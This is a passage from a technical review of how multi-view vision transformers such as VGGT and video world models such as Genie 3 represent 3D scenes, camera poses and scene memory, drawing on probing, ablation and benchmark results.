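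This is much stronger evidence than the hydrant experiment, because it measures final predictions on a set of rendered objects. However, the disabled heads differed from the random ones in more than how well they matched. In VGGT and Depth Anything 3, they were also in the middle layers, whereas the random ones were in early or late layers. Wang and colleagues found that skipping even one of VGGT's middle global-attention layers lowers accuracy markedly, while skipping several early or late ones has little effect. Disabling poorly matching heads in the same middle layers would help show whether the heads' matching ability or their position explains the result.

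Bratulić and colleagues also tried a narrower intervention, removing only the attention between patches that truly matched, or between a patch and the 5-by-5 block around its match. Predictions still got worse, though by less. Removing only the exact matches may have little effect for some combinations of heads, because neighbouring patches supply similar information. The results are some evidence that the heads' matching matters, but the researchers accept that the heads may also do other things.

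The matching depends on more than what two patches look like. When Bratulić and colleagues covered some patches in one image with white squares, about half of the heads that had matched those patches still attended to the correct covered location. VGGT's camera predictions barely changed, while two methods that match visible features did clearly worse. The model must be inferring where the hidden points are from their surroundings. This is some evidence of integration, since a covered patch would have nothing to match if its representation held only its own pixels.

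### Which layers of VGGT do the work

Wang and colleagues found that VGGT's global attention is concentrated on a very small share of patch pairs, mostly ones that show the same part of the scene. The concentration is greatest in the middle layers. They could skip about three quarters of the attention calculations with only a small loss of accuracy if they chose carefully which ones to skip, but skipping them at random reduced accuracy much more. Their method keeps all attention to and from the camera and register tokens, which they report was essential. So these tokens matter too, although part of the benefit may come from not averaging them with patches when the method estimates which pairs are important.

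*RegimeVGGT* (You, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes on the patch tokens at every layer to predict depth, surface orientation and 3D points. It subtracted what a probe could predict from a patch's position, colour and edge strength alone. Most of the improvement came in layers 11 to 18. It also shuffled the patches' keys in one layer at a time, so that patches attended to the wrong places. This affected the predicted cameras most near layer 15 and the predicted depths most near layer 14.

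When You and colleagues removed global attention from the last six layers of VGGT (19 to 24), the model still reconstructed surfaces well but could no longer locate the cameras accurately. The pose score below runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when more camera pairs have errors well under 30 degrees.

| Tokens that receive information from other images in layers 19–24 | Pose score |
|---|---|
| All tokens (normal model) | 0.916 |
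| Only camera and register tokens | 0.797 |
| None | 0.633 |

Cutting off the camera tokens at layer 18 harms the pose estimate, which indicates that they had not yet collected everything they needed. In the middle row, the camera tokens can still read from patches in every image, but the patches no longer receive anything from other images, and the pose estimate still gets worse. You et al. suggest that the camera tokens end up reading out-of-date information. The pose thus appears in the camera token, but computing it involves the patches almost to the end of the network.

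Wang and colleagues found that skipping late layers did little harm. When only the camera and register tokens were updated, You and colleagues saw no problem with short sequences but growing errors with longer ones, so the number of images may explain why the results differ.

### What the camera tokens contain at each layer

A camera token might represent where a camera stood, or only which other photographs look similar. *BlazeVGGT* (Yao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the distances between camera tokens with the true distances between cameras. In the early layers, images taken from neighbouring positions already had similar tokens, but the tokens did not reflect the overall arrangement of the cameras. Around the middle of the network, the distances between tokens began to follow the true differences in viewpoint, more closely for rotation than for position.

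The timing fits the sudden appearance of F in the same part of the network. The early result probably needs no geometry, since neighbouring video frames look nearly the same. These measurements come from a single indoor sequence, so the exact layers may differ in other sequences.

Yao and colleagues used the camera tokens to decide which images were redundant. At each layer, every image still received information, but only from a varied selection of the others. With 2,000 images, this made VGGT about 13 times faster and reduced the error of the reconstructed surfaces from 0.42 to 0.33. Errors in the predicted cameras rose somewhat with 2,000 images but fell with 1,000. The camera tokens are therefore useful for identifying which views add something new, even in layers where they don't yet represent the cameras accurately.

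### Attention from one object to another

Training on several views also seems to change how a network processes a single image. *SpaRRTa* (Kargin, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) compared VGGT with DINOv2-Large, whose weights VGGT starts from, on rendered scenes with three objects, such as a person, a tree and a truck. In layers 15 to 24, the patches of the person attended less to the person and more to the tree and the truck in VGGT than in DINOv2.

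Kargin and colleagues interpret this as a shift from describing objects to encoding relations between them. To test whether relations were easier to read, they trained probes to classify whether one object was left of, right of, in front of or behind another, from the viewpoint of either the camera or a person in the scene. The table gives averages over their five environments; chance is 25%.

| Viewpoint and probe | DINOv2-Large | VGGT |
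|---|---|---|
| Camera, average of all patches | 69.7% | 56.0% |
| Camera, probe with four attention queries | 95.2% | 96.2% |
| Person, average of all patches | 51.7% | 44.3% |
| Person, probe with four attention queries | 74.9% | 76.7% |

VGGT does worse than DINOv2 when the probe gets only the average of the patches, and slightly better when the probe can select patches. Multi-view training seems to have moved spatial information out of the average without adding much that DINOv2 lacked. The gain is only one or two points, which is small for such a visible change in attention. The four-query probe, like other attention probes, may also do some of the comparing itself.

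Kargin and colleagues also suggest that VGGT moves global geometry into its registers, because the token they treat as its summary attends more to the registers. This is weak evidence, since registers can attract attention without contributing anything specific to the image, as they do in the smaller DINOv2 models.

### Whether the pose is in one place

These results may mean that a network concentrates the pose in a token when training requires that token to report it, and otherwise leaves the pose spread over matches between patches. DUSt3R fits the second case reasonably well. Its single-patch probes show that the patches contain their positions in the shared coordinates, and the matching heads explain how the patches could get those positions without a central pose.

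The evidence for the first part is weaker. VGGT's camera tokens contain the pose, and its camera predictions depend on them by design, because the camera readout takes no other input. But Bratulić and colleagues probed only the camera tokens for F in VGGT, and You and colleagues probed only those tokens for pose, so neither experiment can show that the patches lack this information. You and colleagues did probe the patches for 3D points, but in each camera's own coordinates, which don't require a relative pose.

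The design of VGGT suggests that its patch tokens also contain the camera pose. VGGT predicts pointmaps from these tokens, using the first camera's coordinates for every image. If a patch's points are at 1 and 2 metres in its own camera's coordinates and at 5 and 6 metres in the shared ones, its camera must be 4 metres from the first. With enough points in three dimensions, the same comparison gives the full pose. Accurate pointmaps therefore imply that VGGT represents the pose at least twice, once in the camera tokens and once across the patch tokens.

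It is unclear whether the patches get the camera's position from the camera tokens. One could test this by replacing an image's camera token in the middle layers with the token from a run in which that camera was somewhere else. If the pointmap moved along with the predicted camera, the token would be a store of the position that the patches rely on. If only the predicted camera changed, the token would be more like a readout of a position computed in the patches.

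A later model, π³, shows that no camera token is needed to fit the views together. It closely follows VGGT's design but omits the camera tokens. Wang and colleagues report that it produces slightly better reconstructions on most benchmarks and depends less on the order of the images. However, π³ also differs from VGGT in its depth, readouts and training objective, so the improvement may have other causes. It also keeps the register tokens, which could hold a pose even without a training target specific to them.

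## Whether a dedicated scene memory helps

Some designers go beyond adding camera tokens and give a network a dedicated memory for the scene. Comparing these networks with ordinary ones shows whether the memory improves the output. The same experiments are also relevant to the separate question of whether ordinary networks already represent the scene.

### Networks built around a store

The Generative Query Network, which Eslami, Rezende and colleagues described in *Neural Scene Representation and Rendering* (2018), keeps a whole scene in one vector. One part of the model turns each picture of the scene, along with its camera position, into a vector, and the model adds these vectors up. Another part takes the sum and a new camera position and draws the view from there. This second part has no other information about the scene, so the model keeps the scene in one place by design. The scenes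 were simple, mostly rendered rooms with a few objects.

Slot Attention, from *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* by Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), gives each object a vector of its own. In ordinary attention, the weights that one token places on all the others add up to 1. Here, the weights that all the slots place on one patch add up to 1, so the slots compete for the patch:

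$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(k_i \cdot q_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(k_i \cdot q_l / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $k_i$ is the key of patch i and $q_j$ is the query of slot j. If a patch's scaled scores with two slots are 2 and 0, the first slot gets 88% of it and the second gets 12%. After a few rounds, one slot should contain the red square and another the blue circle, which keeps each colour with its shape.

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that slots are mostly no longer needed for finding objects. Segmentation networks trained on large collections of outlined objects separate objects better than slot-based models do, even in kinds of images those networks were not trained on. An ordinary encoder can then process each object with the rest of the image masked out, which helps to classify objects that have misleading backgrounds.

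This removes the need to learn slots inside the network, but it still produces one description per object, which was the purpose of slots. DINOv2's patch tokens are a better reason to doubt that a network needs a separate place for each object, because they carry a good deal of grouping information without slots or outlines.

### Drawing a place from a new viewpoint

In view synthesis, a model receives a few photographs of a place, with the camera position for each, and must produce the picture a camera at another position would take. Many methods first build an explicit 3D model, such as a cloud of coloured blobs. *LVSM* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) instead trained transformers to produce the new picture from the photographs without building an explicit 3D model. Each input token combines the colours of a patch with the lines of sight through its pixels. The tokens for the new picture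 start with only the lines of sight, and the model predicts the colours.

Two versions of the model were compared. In one, a fixed set of extra tokens collects information from the photographs. The model then discards the photographs' own tokens and produces the new picture from the extra ones. The other version has no extra tokens and processes the tokens of the photographs and the new picture together, so that every token can attend to every other.

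The usual measure of quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB):

$$\text{PSNR} = -10 \log_{10}(\text{mean squared error})$$

with pixel values from 0 to 1. Each extra decibel means about 21% less squared error. On videos of homes, the version without a store scored 29.67 dB and the version with fixed scene tokens scored 28.58 dB. The gap was larger on two collections of single objects, at 2.3 and 3.0 dB. The fixed tokens were not a bad store, since they still beat GS-LRM, a leading method with an explicit 3D representation, on the homes (28.10 dB) and on one of the object collections. They just did worse than no store at all.

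Jin and colleagues describe the better version as having no intermediate scene representation. It has no separate one, but its tokens could still represent the scene. The photographs' tokens can attend to the new picture's tokens, so they take in information about the requested viewpoint from the first layer on. The model recomputes whatever it infers about the scene for every new picture, and it can leave out anything that picture doesn't need, such as a lamp that will be out of shot.

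### A store made of all the image tokens

Reprocessing the photographs for every new view takes a lot of computation. *Scaling View Synthesis Transformers* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model called SVSM that processes them once, before it receives the view to draw. SVSM keeps all the photographs' final tokens, and a decoder draws each new picture by attending to these tokens without changing them.

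Most of the computation is in the MLPs. For $V_C$ input photographs and $V_T$ new pictures, its cost grows as

$$\text{LVSM without a store: } V_T (V_C + 1), \qquad \text{SVSM: } V_T + V_C$$

With 8 photographs and 100 new pictures, the total is 100 × 9 = 900 units without a scene memory and 108 with one. The reduction is smaller in training, where the model draws only a few pictures of each scene. With 2 photographs and 6 new pictures, the totals are 18 and 8.

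The table gives results on the videos of homes, with two input photographs. Compute is in units of 10²¹ operations, and the speed is for eight input photographs.

| Model | Scene store | Parameters | Training compute | Quality | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVSM | Fixed set of tokens | 173 million | 2.53 | 28.58 dB | 52.7 |
| LVSM | None | 171 million | 1.60 | 29.67 dB | 8.6 |
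| SVSM | All image tokens | 416 million | 0.77 | 30.01 dB | 49.7 |

SVSM produced the best pictures with less than half the training compute of either LVSM model. Across a thousandfold range of compute budgets, it needed about a third of the compute of the version without a store to reach the same quality. But Kim and colleagues report that SVSM does worse than that version when the two have the same number of parameters and training steps. Using a store that has to serve any viewpoint lowers quality somewhat. SVSM more than makes up for this because its design needs less compute, which allows a larger model and longer training.

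They attribute the earlier failure of stores partly to comparisons at unequal compute. But by their own figures, the LVSM model with fixed tokens performed worse than the one without a store despite using more compute. Unequal compute can't explain that result, so the design of the store is the more likely cause.

It's not obvious that SVSM's store should count as localised. It is in one place in that all the information the decoder gets about the scene passes through the encoder's output. But with 8-pixel patches, each 256-by-256 photograph adds 1,024 tokens to that output, so eight photographs give 8,192, and no small part of the network holds the scene. In the terms generally used for trained networks, the representation is distributed but has a single point of access.

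The good picture quality also doesn't show that the tokens are integrated. The encoder lets photographs exchange information, so it could work out a common layout, but the decoder could also do much of that work by looking up the lamp in each photograph and combining the results. Retraining the model with an encoder that can't compare photographs would show how much the quality depends on integration before the viewpoint is known.

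A smaller store may still be possible. Lin, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *TTB*, start from a model that saves the keys and values of all its image tokens, which they call a "global scene state". It grows with every photograph. For each new scene, they train a small network inside each layer to reproduce what attention would retrieve for a given line of sight. The model then discards the keys and values and keeps only the weights of the small networks, whose size doesn't depend on the number of photographs.

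This model's pictures were of about the same quality, and it drew them up to 23 times faster. Earlier models that replaced attention entirely with such networks produced clearly worse pictures. So a fixed-size store can work well if the model first compares the photographs in full and then compresses the result. The scene is kept in one module but spread over that module's weights.

### Scenes that have to survive out of view

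In view synthesis, the photographs remain available to the model throughout. The task is harder for a video world model, which generates video in response to a user's movements. When the user turns away from a room and then back, the model has to show the room again, but the current frame no longer contains it. The model has to use earlier frames, store the room in some other form, or generate a new one.

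According to Google DeepMind (2025), worlds generated by its Genie 3 model stay largely consistent for several minutes, and the model's visual memory reaches back about one minute. The company calls this consistency emergent and contrasts Genie 3 with methods that depend on an explicit 3D representation. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds* reports that the model uses up to a minute of earlier material for each frame.

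A world can stay consistent for longer than a one-minute memory if the user keeps returning to each place within a minute. The account rules out a 3D model supplied from outside, but it leaves open whether Genie 3 forms a compact description of the scene or mostly relies on its earlier frames.

*WorldProbe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested ten other publicly available models on long explorations of up to 180 seconds. Another AI model steered the camera, adapting its route to what appeared. The researchers estimated the camera's path from the generated frames, then picked out frames that showed roughly the same place at least 8 seconds apart. A vision-language model rated how well these frames agreed.

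Overall memory scores ranged from 3.78 to 6.53 out of 10. The models often kept a place recognisable after short absences and small changes of viewpoint, but often replaced it with something incompatible after longer absences or when the camera returned from another direction. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models behave more like "local re-renderers" than systems with a lasting memory of the whole space.

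Their average scores also don't support their claim that coarse layout often survives while texture is lost. All ten models scored higher for texture than for layout. The best model, AlayaWorld, scored 6.71 for texture and 6.12 for layout, and the worst, LingBot-World, scored 4.37 and 3.22. Texture and layout scores may not be directly comparable, even on the same scale.

Another weakness of the scores is that the researchers decide which frames show the same place by estimating the camera's path from the same video they are testing for consistency. If the scene changes while out of view, the estimated path may be wrong.

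### Returning to the same view and to a new one

In *SceneMemBench*, Si, Lyu and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in part of their test by using recorded camera paths through 33 rendered scenes. For 600 paths, they gave each model the true video up to just before the camera returned, let it generate the last few seconds, and compared its final frame with the true one. In 60 other cases, each model generated the whole video from a starting image, and a vision-language model compared the first frame with the frame on return.

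The table covers only paths that ended at a new view of something seen earlier. It excludes paths that ended at a view that had already appeared, which a model could reproduce by copying an old frame. Content similarity is the cosine similarity between DINOv2's summary tokens for the generated and true frames, and layout is a rating from 0 to 1.

| Model | How it keeps the past | Content similarity, true history | Depth error, true history | Layout, whole video generated |
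|---|---|---|---|---|
| HY-WorldPlay | Retrieves old frames | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Matrix-Game 3 | Retrieves old frames | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Matrix-Game 3.5 | Places old patches in 3D | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Zing-World 0.5 | Cache of limited size | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| LingBot-World v2 | Managed cache | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| SANA-WM | Running summary and attention | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
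| Happy Oyster | Closed model | not tested | not tested | 0.34 |
| Genie 3 | Closed model | not tested | not tested | 0.52 |

The three models that retrieve old frames or patches by camera position had the lowest depth errors. They differ from the others in much more than memory, so this is at most weak evidence that the memory helps.

The six open models reproduced familiar views better than they generated new views of a place seen earlier. Si and colleagues scored both against the exact final frame, and the average content similarity was 0.78 for familiar views after a rotation and 0.60 for new ones. Movement alone doesn't explain the gap, because paths that moved away and came back to a familiar view scored 0.88. DINOv2 had a similar weakness, in that it represented each visible surface well but didn't connect distant views.

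Genie 3 had the highest average on every rating. For familiar views, it scored 0.95 for showing the same scene, 0.85 for appearance and 0.82 for layout. For new views, it scored 0.77, 0.65 and 0.52. Its lead over HY-WorldPlay in showing the same scene was too small to be reliable with 30 cases per task, but its leads in appearance and layout were clearer. It sometimes failed outright, showing a different scene on return.

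Its lowest layout score, 0.30, came from paths where the camera moved forward and then looked back. The two frames compared on these paths face opposite ways, and the automatic judge agreed with human judges about layout in only 62% of such comparisons, so the automatic judge's errors may explain part of the low score.

### Evidence that the models use what they saw

A model could also score fairly well by guessing, since a courtyard usually has more courtyard behind the camera. Si and colleagues tested this on 48 paths by giving the six open models the full history, only the last two seconds, or only the last frame. Content similarity averaged 0.66 with the full history, 0.51 with two seconds and 0.48 with one frame. Every model did better with the full history than with one frame, so earlier views helped.

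In Matrix-Game 3.5, covering the object of interest in the early frames of one path lowered the similarity of that region on return from 0.79 to −0.03, while covering an equal area elsewhere left it at 0.80. The model drew a grey area where the object should have been, apparently reproducing the cover. HY-WorldPlay showed a weaker effect, with similarity falling from 0.70 to 0.58 when the object was covered and staying at 0.72 when the other area was. These results come from only two models and one path, but the control makes it unlikely that covering just any part of the image caused the drop.

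### A memory in explicit 3D

Matrix-Game 3.5 is the only model in the benchmark with an explicit 3D memory. It estimates the depth of each old frame and uses the camera's position to place the frame's patches in shared 3D coordinates. To generate a new view, it projects the patches into that view and keeps the nearest surface wherever several overlap.

It had a lower depth error on new views than Matrix-Game 3, which retrieves whole frames, and slightly better surface orientation, but much lower content similarity. Si and colleagues say this supports the idea that explicit geometry helps to recover structure, but they caution against generalising from one model.

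The benefit is uncertain even for this model. The difference in surface orientation was within the margin of error. The benchmark also measures depth with Depth Anything 3, the network that Matrix-Game 3.5 uses to build its memory, so the model may score well partly because it shares that network's errors.

The advantage disappeared when the model had to generate the whole video. Its layout score on new views was then 0.13, compared with 0.37 for Matrix-Game 3. The model with the 3D memory did very well when the camera turned away and retraced its path (0.89), but poorly when the camera turned through a full circle (0.17). One plausible reason is that errors in generated frames enter the 3D memory and reappear in later frames, whereas a true history fills the memory with correct frames.

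### Learned memories

Two other models have learned memories, so training determines the form in which the scene is kept. *WorldCrafter* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an encoder first trained for view synthesis. The encoder combines nine old frames into one representation, using frames that together cover as much as possible of the area about to come into view. The model then queries this representation with the upcoming camera positions and passes a fixed number of tokens to the video generator.

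Over 725 videos, frames on return matched the first visit with a PSNR of 18.0 dB, compared with 14.1 dB for the best rival. The comparison with altered versions of WorldCrafter itself is more informative, because the video generator and the number of memory tokens it receives stay the same:

| Memory | PSNR on return |
|---|---|
| Full model | 18.0 dB |
| Frames chosen by similarity to the requested view, not joint coverage | 17.1 dB |
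| Encoder not trained together with the generator | 16.9 dB |
| Summary made without knowing the requested view | 16.5 dB |
| Four old frames in place of the learned memory | 13.9 dB |

Replacing the learned memory with old frames made the generated frames 4.1 dB worse, or about two and a half times the squared error. This is the best evidence here that combining views before generation helps. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining views, because the learned memory draws on nine frames and the replacement on four. The version with old frames also followed the requested camera path much less accurately, so some of its frames may show a different view from the frames they are compared with.

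A summary made without knowing the requested view loses 1.5 dB, which fits the results from view synthesis. A summary made for one viewpoint can leave out the rest of the scene, which helps when space is limited. This also means that the tokens the generator receives do not describe the whole scene. The larger representation they come from is more likely to do so.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World-T³*, store the past in weights that change while the model runs. When old frames drop out of the generator's limited context, the model writes them into a matrix W in each layer, by solving

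$$\min_{W} \sum_i w_i \|v_i - W\phi_i\|^2 + \lambda \|W - W_0\|^2$$

Here $v_i$ describes the content of old frames, $\phi_i$ encodes the lines of sight from their camera, and each $w_i$ is a learned importance weight. The last term keeps W near its starting value $W_0$. To recall a place, the model multiplies W by the $\phi$ of the requested view. The memory stays the same size however long the video gets.

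Solving for W helps when views overlap. If $\phi_1 = (1, 0)$ and $\phi_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, a memory that just added up the products $v_i\phi_i^\top$ would return $v_1 + 0.6v_2$ for the first view instead of $v_1$. With a small λ, the least-squares solution returns almost exactly $v_1$.

In 120 ten-second clips, the camera moved for five seconds and then retraced its path. World-T³ scored 18.31 dB against the true recorded views, compared with 13.52 dB for the best rival, SANA-WM. The error in the camera's rotation also fell, from 3.3° to 1.1°. World-T³ matched its earlier frames as well on the third of clips with the widest turns as on the third with the narrowest, while Matrix-Game 3 did noticeably worse on the widest.

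It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the memory. The other models differ from World-T³ in training data and architecture, and Wu and colleagues trained World-T³ partly on clips played forwards and then backwards, which closely resemble the test. World-T³ also keeps its opening frames in context at all times, so it can use them directly when the camera returns. The camera typically turned only 38°, less than half its field of view, so much of the starting view would have stayed in sight unless the camera also moved a long way. Running the same trained model with the matrix frozen at $W_0$ would show whether it relies on what it writes to the matrix.

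### What a model without a store may already contain

A gain from added memory does not prove that the original model had no representation of the scene. A video model might represent a room well while the room is in view, then lose that representation when the frames drop out of context. The pointmap probes suggest something like this, because they recovered a good deal of shared 3D layout from video generators that had no added memory. In that case, the added memory would help the model retain what it could already represent.

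A model's success with a memory is equally weak evidence that the scene is assembled in that memory. A bank of old frames, indexed by camera position, contains everything the user has seen but doesn't relate the frames to one another. If the generator draws a correct new view from three of those frames, it was the generator that combined them. LVSM without a store probably works in much the same way.

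The experiment with shortened histories comes close to testing whether a model also carries the scene forward in its recent tokens. With only the last two seconds of video, the six models did little better than with a single frame. But Si and colleagues recomputed the models' internal states from the shortened video, so the recent frames' tokens could not contain anything from the older frames. Testing this would require letting a model process the full history, then blocking its access to the older frames and any separate memory while leaving the recent tokens unchanged. If a lamp that had been out of view for ten seconds then reappeared in the right place, the recent tokens must have contained more of the room than their own frames showed.
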